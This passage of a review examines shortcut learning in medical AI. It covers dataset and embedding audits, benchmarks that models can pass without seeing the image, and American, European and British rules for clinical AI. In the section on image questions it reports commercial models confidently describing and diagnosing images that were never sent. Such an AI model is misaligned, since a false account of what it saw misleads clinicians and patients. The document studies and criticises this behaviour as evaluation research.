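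Dawood and colleagues accept using such models for triage, with confirmatory testing, but not as replacements for molecular tests. They want future models to learn causal relationships between biomarkers and tissue. That may be impossible for some biomarkers because, as they acknowledge, not every mutation has a consistent visible effect. If a BRAF mutation caused no visible changes beyond those caused by MSI, training a model to detect signs of the mutation could not raise its AUC above 0.50 among tumors with the same MSI status.

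When biomarkers have visible effects, separating those effects requires tumours with many different combinations of biomarkers. Ten biomarkers that are each present or absent have 1,024 possible combinations. Even if all 8,221 patients in the study had the same type of cancer, there would be an average of about eight patients per combination, and the rare combinations would have none.

### Auditing a dataset before training

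Stratified evaluation requires someone to choose which features to hold constant. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that produces a shortlist of these features by examining a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The tool comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images.

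G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute A, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. The first, utility, measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and MI stands for mutual information. In the invented table, uncertainty about the BRAF mutation is 0.47 bits, and knowing a tumour's MSI status reduces it by 0.12 bits, or about a quarter. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the measure for chance agreement.)

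The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. A network might do this by recognising the disease and guessing the attribute from that, so Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks on the images with each label, such as one on malignant lesions and another on benign ones.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores well on both measures. These are some of the results for 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign:

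| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Networks could predict an image's original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The original size probably reflects the type of camera or the clinic. Networks could also detect skin colour fairly well, but it did not help predict the label in this dataset. Age was somewhat useful for predicting the label but was hard to detect.

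To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the training images and varied how closely it followed the label. They then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark had followed the label as closely as the highest-ranked attributes did, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since a real attribute is usually harder to detect than the mark, and its relationship to the label rarely reverses completely at a new hospital.

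G-AUDIT can't separate shortcuts from legitimate evidence. Drenkow and colleagues note that a feature causally relevant to the task can also score highly on both measures, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge each high-scoring feature. In a dataset of BRAF mutations, MSI would probably rank near the top, and whether it counted as a shortcut would again depend on what the model was for. Because the tool scores attributes one at a time, it could also miss two that predict the label only in combination.

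### Auditing a model's embeddings

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that searches a trained model's embeddings of its inputs for information about an attribute beyond what the label explains. The toolkit includes more than 20 detection methods, among them linear probes and clustering, and counts how many give a positive result. Cajas and colleagues tested 13 of the methods on embeddings of chest X-rays.

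In one collection, six to eight of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on the model. But three of the 13 also reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset that had none. Without those three, the count was three to five out of ten. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated false detections on the artificial data, which supports the toolkit's approach of combining methods. However, most of the chest X-ray results would not meet that requirement.

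The linear probes easily detected sex but missed race, which several other methods detected. Cajas and colleagues infer that the models store race in a less linear form, so an audit that used only linear probes could miss it. But the evidence for race is weak, since only two of the ten remaining methods detected it in the second collection.

Cajas and colleagues warn that an alarm doesn't prove there is a shortcut either, because the model may not use the attribute, as with the quotient in the digit-extraction networks. Stratified evaluation would be a sensible next step.

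Both tools, like stratified evaluation, can check only attributes that have been recorded. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 colorectal tumours had recorded each patient's age and sex and the scanner used, but not MSI status. If none of these attributes was related to BRAF mutations, G-AUDIT would give each a utility near zero, and the model's AUC would stay close to 0.80 in every group the hospital could form. The model would therefore pass each check even though it detected only MSI.

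## Medical image questions answered without the image

The hospital that never recorded MSI status could not discover that its pathology model depended on it. Models that answer written questions about medical images are easier to check, because a tester can leave out the image and count how many answers are still right. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this at Stanford with leading commercial models. The models kept most of their accuracy and often described the missing image as though they could see it.

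### Describing images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford wrote 200 questions that each refer to an image, such as a chest X-ray or a car's number plate, and gave them to models without the image. A careful model should point out that the image is missing. They tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They call the share of questions that a model answers confidently its mirage rate, and the average across these models was more than 60%. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised this rate to 90–100% for most of them.

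When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified it. In another experiment, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than it reported normal findings. The team had told the model that an image was attached, so the experiment mainly shows what might happen when an upload fails without warning.

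The mirage rate is a slightly loose measure. GPT-5 judged answers only on whether they mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident one-word answer with no visual detail would also have counted as a mirage.

### The mirage score

To measure how much of a benchmark result survives without images, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

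A model's mirage score is its accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them, so a model that gets 60% of questions right without images and 80% with them scores 75%. Across six benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average mirage scores of 70–80%. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (specialist medical questions). The others covered academic subjects and video. Average scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

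Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every pair of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy gained from them. In the invented example, 60 points exceeds 20. This is equivalent to every mirage score being above 50%, which is very easy to achieve on yes/no questions. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in the test are yes/no, so tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Any model that did this well without the images, and scored less than 100% with them, would have a mirage score above 50%.

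Subtracting the accuracy c expected from guessing gives a fairer measure:

(accuracy without images − c) ÷ (accuracy with images − c).

For the invented model, the corrected score is 33% if the questions are yes/no and 67% if they have five options. The correction can change the conclusion. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports average accuracies of 76.2% with the real image and 54.4% with text alone, across 21 model-dataset combinations with yes/no answers. The mirage score is 71%, within the range that Asadi and colleagues found, but the corrected score is only 17% if guessing gets half the answers right.

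The claim about every pair also conflicts with numbers elsewhere in the Stanford paper. For a later experiment, Asadi and colleagues give the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images, from which one can calculate these scores:

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
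| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

On both benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro's gain in accuracy from seeing the images was larger than its accuracy without them. The counts may come from a different run, but they make the general claim doubtful. In these counts, the most accurate model with images was also the least accurate without them.

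### How the text gives answers away

Asadi and colleagues tested how much the wording of a benchmark's questions reveals about the answers. They removed every image from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

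This shows that the questions contain strong cues, but not that the other models use them. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test and had nothing else to learn from. The same caution applies to the networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on the margins of X-rays.

The wrong options can be part of the cue. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft, selected 175 questions from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians had agreed that these questions require the image, and many ask only "What is the diagnosis?", followed by five options. The researchers then replaced some of the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. GPT-5's accuracy was:

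| Wrong options replaced | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Unrelated options are easy to rule out with the image, but without it GPT-5's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, even though the right answer was still on the list. GPT-5 must therefore have been using the original combination of options. It may have seen the published questions during training and recognised them by their options. Question writers also tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right one could stand out as the option most like the others.

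A model's score without images also depends on how it responds to the prompt. GPT-4o got only 3.4% of the 175 questions right without the image because it usually refused to answer. In the Stanford study, GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and told it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there, and that tests that ask for a guess may underestimate how much the model can infer from the text. They did not examine the model's internals, and the altered prompt also asked for reasons, so the instruction may simply have made the model more cautious.

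### Whether the model uses the image when it has one

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it gets one. In one of the Microsoft examples, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, both with and without the image. When Gu and colleagues substituted an image of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining that can also mark the skin, GPT-5 switched to endocarditis. It also switched correctly for an image of lichen planus, but answered dermatomyositis again for one of porphyria.

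Accuracy alone limits how far a model can ignore its images. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without the images and 80% with them, the images must change its answer on at least 20% of questions. They can change it on at most 60%, because the model must answer at least 40% correctly both times. The mirage score doesn't narrow this range.

Swapping in another patient's image while keeping the text is a much more direct test. It works like activation patching, with the new image as the donor. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, choosing images that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and they concluded that it relied on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the evidence.

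The result is better evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have kept its original answers, 83.3% of which were now wrong, so it could have scored at most 16.7%. GPT-5's score may have fallen to 51.7% because the new images were harder to interpret, a possibility Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers found the new images through a web search and checked that each matched its diagnosis, whereas the journal had picked the originals for a teaching quiz.

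A swap can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as a difference in image quality. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* controls for this by comparing swaps to an X-ray with the opposite finding against swaps to a different patient's X-ray with the same finding. Suppose a model changes its answer on 70% of the first kind and 15% of the second. Its score is the difference, 55 percentage points, which measures how much more often the answer changes when the finding does. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text scores zero.

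Even a large difference could come from a chest drain or side marker that tends to accompany the finding. *ModaLens* (2026) removes some of these alternatives by taking the substitute from another examination of the same patient in 3,180 of 3,199 cases, which keeps characteristics such as the patient's sex largely constant. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses similar-looking images with different correct answers. Neither design can exclude a drain that was present at only one of the two examinations, so the tester would still have to compare images with and without the drain.

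### Replacing the correct answer

The same question applies to text-only medical tests. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option (in one case, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the replacement was the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, writing out their reasoning first.

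| Model | Original version, right out of 68 | Altered version, right out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical problem is the same. But the altered questions may be harder, because they require deciding that no option is good enough rather than choosing the best one available. Doctors might also do worse on them, but the study didn't test any.

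DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same original score but ended up 17 questions apart, which extra difficulty alone doesn't explain. They must differ in some way the original test didn't detect. That could be how much they depend on familiar answers, but it could also be how well they cope with hard questions or with this particular phrase.

Researchers could also put "None of the other answers" in place of a wrong option to test whether the phrase itself makes a model more or less likely to choose an option. They could ask the question without any options to test whether the model can produce the answer unaided. If it recommends reassurance but fails to choose "None of the other answers" when given options, its difficulty is with the format rather than the medicine. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

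### Four grades of evidence for a shortcut

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, deal with the problem of difficulty more thoroughly. They examined 7,706 questions from six medical image benchmarks and graded the evidence that a question contains a shortcut:

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Screened | A rule or a model flags a possible cue, such as a correct option that is longer than the rest |
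| Supported by ablation | Models can still answer when part of the input is missing |
| Supported by repair | Removing the cue, while keeping the medical content and the right answer, changes how models respond |
| Validated by experts | Medical experts agree that the edited question is still valid and that the cue is weaker |

For the ablations, the researchers gave models different parts of each question. Guessing would get about 22% right.

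| Input | Average of 13 open-model set-ups | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |

Adding the image to the options raised accuracy by 14 points in the open models and 20 in GPT-5.4, so the models get information from images. Much of the information in the images also seems to be available from the text. This overlap isn't always a flaw, since a patient's history can legitimately point to a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each cue by whether it lets a model answer without doing what the question is meant to test.

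The researchers repaired questions to test individual cues. In 306 questions where the correct option was the longest, they used GPT-5.4 to lengthen one or two wrong options, and average accuracy across 17 model set-ups fell by 6.6 percentage points. It fell by 3.5 points when they removed conspicuous words such as "never" from wrong options, and by 4.8 points when they removed distinctive wording about location or procedure.

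After the edits, models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, the extra mistakes should have spread across all the wrong options. The pattern fits a preference for long answers, but the added words might also have made those options more convincing.

A reverse experiment makes that explanation less likely. The researchers shortened only the correct option and showed models the options without the question or image. Models chose the correct option 6.8 points less often. In the 71 questions where the correct option was no longer the longest, they chose the longest wrong option 4.8 points more often, although its wording hadn't changed. In 21 questions where the text was unchanged, the result barely changed.

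Medical experts reviewed 150 of the repaired questions from all three groups. They judged 142 fully valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. They also found that the edit had at least partly weakened the cue in 148 of the 150.

There is therefore good evidence that models use option length, but the effect on a whole benchmark is small. The correct option was the longest in 1,664 questions. If the 6.6-point drop applied to all of them, removing the cue would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 points, a small part of the 54% that models achieved without images. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model in the study, lost only 1.8 points on the 306 repaired questions, and the 95% interval included zero. Wang and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse errors but did not test it on the benchmarks.

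### Removing questions that models can answer without images

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74–77% of the questions in the three benchmarks they cleaned. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the models scored 15–23% with images, down from 62–69% on the full set.

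Luck accounts for part of the removal. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. So about half the questions would be removed even if the text contained no cues.

The method also keeps only questions that every model got wrong when it saw only the text. When the image doesn't help, a model will often repeat its wrong guess and so score below chance. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where random guessing would score 20%. The fall in accuracy therefore exaggerates how much the models had relied on text.

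Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed order on two of the three benchmarks, but their scores were only one or two points apart on about 500 questions, which is within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three, before and after cleaning.

Wang and colleagues combined filtering with repair to make MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions chosen from 4,432. Models got 5.2% right from the text alone, again well below chance, and 26.6% with the full input. The image must therefore have changed their answers on at least 21% of the questions. The models got slightly more right, 28.5%, with the image and options but no question text. Medical experts examined a sample of 70 errors and attributed 15 mainly to misreading the image, 21 to faulty reasoning, and 29 to problems with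 the question or its data.

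## What regulators and standards require of clinical AI

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually relies on a regulator to have checked the evidence for it. Four kinds of evidence could help reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut: its performance, the data its developers used, what users are told about its answers, and how it computes them. American, European and British rules mostly call for the first two. They also call for some explanation to users, but where they address a model's internals, they cover its design and training rather than the algorithm it has learned.

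### The American rules and their legal force

A company that wants to sell diagnostic AI in the United States normally has to apply to the FDA to market it as a medical device. In the most common application, the 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for devices with the highest risk. An AI device can be substantially equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, so two equivalent devices can work in very different ways.

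The most detailed advice on what to include in an application is in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which FDA issued as a draft in January 2025. In July 2026, FDA still labelled it "Draft" and "Not for implementation". FDA had put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year ending in September 2026, a list of documents that its device centre intends to publish "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*).

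Even the final version will not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. Binding duties come from statutes and regulations. For example, manufacturers must follow the quality system rules and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A company that publishes a 510(k) summary must include enough detail for readers to understand why FDA found the device equivalent.

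### What the draft recommends about shortcuts

The FDA warns that a model can learn features "unique to specific scanners, patient subpopulations, or clinical sites" that have little to do with the patient's condition. Its examples include data in which one instrument took all the images of diseased patients, and melanoma photographs that contain a ruler. It adds that such features are particularly hard to find when they appear in both the development and validation data. DeGrave and colleagues gave the same warning about testing COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals.

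Most of the draft's remedies concern data. FDA reasons that "the model is part of the mechanism of action" of an AI device, so its reviewers need to know how the company collected and used the data behind the model. A company should name the clinical sites, give the collection dates, and describe the patients, the severity of their disease and the imaging equipment. It should keep the test data away from the model's developers and generally draw those data from sites that supplied no development data. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

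The draft also recommends stratified evaluation, with companies normally reporting performance separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment (such as camera brand) and other relevant confounding factors. Reporting by site would expose the imaginary pneumonia model that recognised only the hospital, because it did no better than chance within either hospital.

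Breaking results down by site would be less useful for detecting a model that relies on chest drains, because patients with and without drains attend the same hospital. Drains could count as one of the "other relevant confounding factors", but someone would have to think of them, or find them with a tool such as G-AUDIT. Subgroups can also be small. FDA expects a study to include a reasonable number of patients from each subgroup, but it doesn't expect enough for a statistically conclusive result unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

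The draft also describes tests that change a model's inputs. FDA recommends checking, in proportion to the risk, whether the model performs reliably under foreseeable changes in its data and conditions of use, and notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to rotation, changes in light and random noise. These tests can reveal a fragile model, but one that relies on a chest drain could pass them all, because the drain is still visible in a slightly rotated or darker film.

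The draft comes closest to addressing what a model measures when it mentions construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. FDA says devices similar to survey instruments, which measure less well-defined properties of patients, may need evidence of construct validity. Pathology models that predict a BRAF mutation by detecting MSI raise a similar concern about what is being measured, but FDA does not mention construct validity for image classifiers.

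### Describing a model and explaining its answers

The FDA recommends a description of the model's inputs and outputs, architecture, features, parameters, loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and training method, in enough detail to "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model".

That would be a demanding standard for most published research, but it concerns how to build the model. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models would all have fitted the same description, yet some relied on word overlap much more than others. A practitioner following a perfect description of one model could easily have produced another with different weaknesses. If the company also submits the trained weights, researchers could in principle investigate what the model computes, but the draft doesn't recommend probing, ablation or activation patching.

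The FDA treats explanation mainly as a matter of safe use. It defines transparency as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design in a way people can understand and act on. It says tools for explaining a model's output can increase users' confidence but "could also significantly mislead users", so companies should validate them with the people who will use them. Chapagai and colleagues' heatmaps, which were poor at flagging false alarms, show why this validation is needed.

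The validation FDA has in mind could still leave it uncertain whether a heatmap accurately describes the model. A usability study can establish whether radiologists understand the heatmap and make better decisions with it, but it can't replace a test such as covering the highlighted area to see whether the model's output changes.

The FDA also recommends testing the clinician and the device together when the clinician makes the final decision. For imaging software that assists with diagnosis, this usually means a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. A doctor might notice and reject some answers that come from a shortcut, so the two together can perform better than the model alone. The study would still not show how the model reached its answers.

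### Planned changes to a model

Companies often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes certain changes in advance and how it will make and test them. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance, but its recommendations are not binding.

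Such a plan sets out the evidence required for each new version, normally including proof that it meets performance targets fixed beforehand. Retraining can change how a model works without changing its score, as the repeated training runs showed. Suppose a company retrains a pneumonia model on films from a new group of hospitals, and the new version learns to recognise chest drains. If the plan's test set has drains in the same proportions, the new version could still meet the target. Adding films that show pneumonia without drains, or drains without pneumonia, could reveal the change.

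The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices also recommends monitoring for changes in performance after release, such as those caused by new patients or altered input data. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application, but it can make one a condition of premarket approval.

### Software whose advice a clinician can check

Under a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued earlier that month. To fall outside the definition of a device, software must meet four criteria:

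1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

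Of the American rules, the fourth criterion comes closest to requiring reasons for a model's output. FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the software, including the data and clinical studies they relied on. The software should also show clinicians the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs. FDA adds that clinicians can more easily understand a recommendation if they see "how the logic was applied for the patient". This advice applies however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

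In one of FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching the patient's records to clinical guidelines. The doctor can read the guidelines and see which criteria the patient meets, and so can check whether the evidence supports the recommendation without knowing how the program found the match. A language model that produced the same list by an unknown method could pass the same check if it cited the right guideline and facts.

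The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially when they have little time. It does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion. National Law Review notes that this could affect many health care settings.

Most of the medical models in the earlier cases would remain devices even if they passed the test of independent review, because software that analyses an X-ray or a pathology slide fails the first criterion. A program that suggests a diagnosis using only a radiologist's written report on the X-ray may still fall outside the definition of a device. The law therefore makes reviewable reasons a condition for some software to avoid device regulation, but doesn't impose that condition on the image models that remain regulated.

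### Generative models

Models that answer open-ended medical questions are harder to test than classifiers, because nobody can list all the inputs they might receive. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments by 19 October 2026 on how to assess and monitor them. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no current expectations.

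Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explores a two-stage assessment modelled on the training of doctors. The first stage would use benchmarks to test clinical knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to generalise. The second would confirm performance under real or clinically representative conditions, with methods ranging from tests on past patient records to a prospective study.

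This would still be evidence about performance. The first stage could also have the same problems as existing medical benchmarks, in which models often choose the right answer without seeing the image. The paper also acknowledges that many companies build on another developer's model and know little about its architecture or training data. These companies could not easily supply even the description that FDA's draft recommends for other AI devices.

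### The public file of one authorised product

FDA's draft recommends that a public summary state the type of model, the size and sources of its datasets, the patients' demographics, how the company kept training and test data separate, and how certain the results are. Companies can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An older product, IDx-DR, gives an idea of what outsiders can learn in practice. FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, without a specialist interpreting the photographs.

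The FDA's announcement of the decision describes a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy (173 of 198) and 89.5% of those without it (556 of 621). The patient counts come from the developers' trial report (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

Readers can therefore tell that the test covered several sites like those where the product would be used. But the 198 patients with the disease average only about 20 per site. If the software had detected 17 of 20 at one site, the 95% interval for its sensitivity there would run from about 64% to 95%. The trial report also describes the participants' age, sex and ethnicity, but dividing the 198 patients by any of these leaves similarly small groups.

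All the photographs came from one model of camera, and the FDA authorised the software only for use with that model. The study therefore can't show how the software performs with other cameras, but the restriction prevents the failure D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested eye-disease models on images from an unfamiliar camera.

In the trial report, Abràmoff and colleagues describe separate detectors for visible signs of retinopathy, such as haemorrhages and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and a further model that combines the detectors' results. The designers therefore chose some of the intermediate quantities that an ordinary network would develop in training. But each detector is still a trained network, and one trained to find haemorrhages might rely partly on something that tends to accompany them.

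The authorisation also set binding conditions for later devices of the same type. Their makers must give FDA a full description of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms, and must measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. In this regulation, "algorithms" most naturally means the methods the developers designed. The public doesn't necessarily see this documentation.

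### The European Union

The main European law for clinical AI products is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR). Most software that supports diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. The MDR requires software to have "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use", and manufacturers must support their claims with a clinical evaluation.

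European guidance divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the output is associated with the medical condition, that the software produces the output accurately, and that the output is useful in the intended patients. A model that predicts BRAF mutations could satisfy the first part while detecting only MSI, because that part concerns the well-established link between the mutation and the disease or its treatment. The model's errors could appear only in the other two parts, and whether they did would depend on how many tumours in the test had MSI without the mutation, or the mutation without MSI.

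The MDR also requires the technical file to describe the "principles of operation of the device and its mode of action", with scientific evidence if necessary. This requirement applies to every device, including implants and surgical instruments. Read broadly, it could include how a trained network reaches its answers, but the MDR doesn't specify any test of a network's internal computation.

European buyers may also find less public evidence than American ones. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. Most imaging software is in neither group, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer for the evidence.

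The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need a notified body. Four of its articles are especially relevant:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 10 | Training, validation and test data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative", and an examination for possible biases |
| 13 | Operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" |
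| 14 | Design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output and resist relying on it too much |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with accuracy stated in the instructions |

Article 10 is broad enough to cover a dataset in which every positive film came from one source and every negative film from another. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act's list of technical documents includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the main design choices. Like FDA's model description, this description could be complete without identifying the rule that training produced.

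These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For other high-risk uses, the requirements apply from December 2027. Until August 2028, the MDR remains the main source of binding requirements for a clinical imaging model in the EU.

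### Britain and the international principles

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European directives. The regulations require manufacturers to validate software by up-to-date methods and to evaluate devices clinically, but contain no specific rules on how a neural network reaches its answers. Some software is in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare compliance themselves. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices after sale.

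The MHRA is reforming these regulations and intends to move some software into higher classes that need independent assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock programme, in which companies and regulators try out ways of testing AI devices. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. The programme's findings and the commission's advice change a manufacturer's legal duties only if the government turns them into regulation.

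American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, adopted a revised set in January 2025. The principles recommend but do not require representative data, independent training and test sets, tests under clinically relevant conditions, clear information for users and monitoring after release.

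The principle that training and test sets should be independent is the most useful against shortcuts, because it covers shared patients, equipment and sites as well as duplicate images. If a developer randomly split films from one hospital, the two sets would contain different films, but the films would come from the same scanners and have the same side markers. None of the principles calls for evidence about which algorithm a trained model uses.

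### Standards for reporting and appraising studies

Researchers have developed three relevant standards for the published studies that regulators and hospitals often rely on. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reporting studies that develop or test prediction models. STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge a prediction model's quality, its risk of bias and its relevance to their own patients. The checklists aren't laws, but journals can require researchers to follow them.

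Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should report their data sources, the number and location of centres, and any differences between the development and test data. They should also report performance in key subgroups and, if they examined it, how performance varied between hospitals. A reader could use this information to discover that a pneumonia model worked only when the test data pooled X-rays from hospitals with different rates of disease.

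One PROBAST+AI question, whether researchers obtained the predictors in a similar way for all participants, would be particularly effective at exposing problems in the first COVID-19 detectors. For an X-ray model, the predictors come from the image. In DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset I, the positive and negative films came from separate collections, so a reader could answer no without seeing any accuracy figures.

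Under STARD-AI, researchers should report how participants entered the study, where the data came from, how they divided the data, and how the AI system performed across relevant groups. These details could reveal that an eye-disease model had been given images from only one type of camera. They are less likely to reveal the longest-option cue in medical exam questions, because the cue is in the wording of the test and researchers may not know about it.

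Such checklists improve reporting, but a study can comply with one even if its model relies on a shortcut. An author who reports that all the positive films came from websites has met the requirement to name the source. A reviewer must then recognise the problem.

TRIPOD+AI calls for details of the full model in a form that lets others evaluate it, such as code or an online interface. This may be its most helpful item for studying mechanisms. With an interface, other researchers could swap side markers or remove the image from a question. With the code and trained weights, they could also replace activations to test which internal quantities affect the answer.

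### The documents compared

The table shows what each document asks for. "Binding" means that the law itself imposes the duty.

| Document | Status | Performance | Data | Explanation to users | Internal mechanism |
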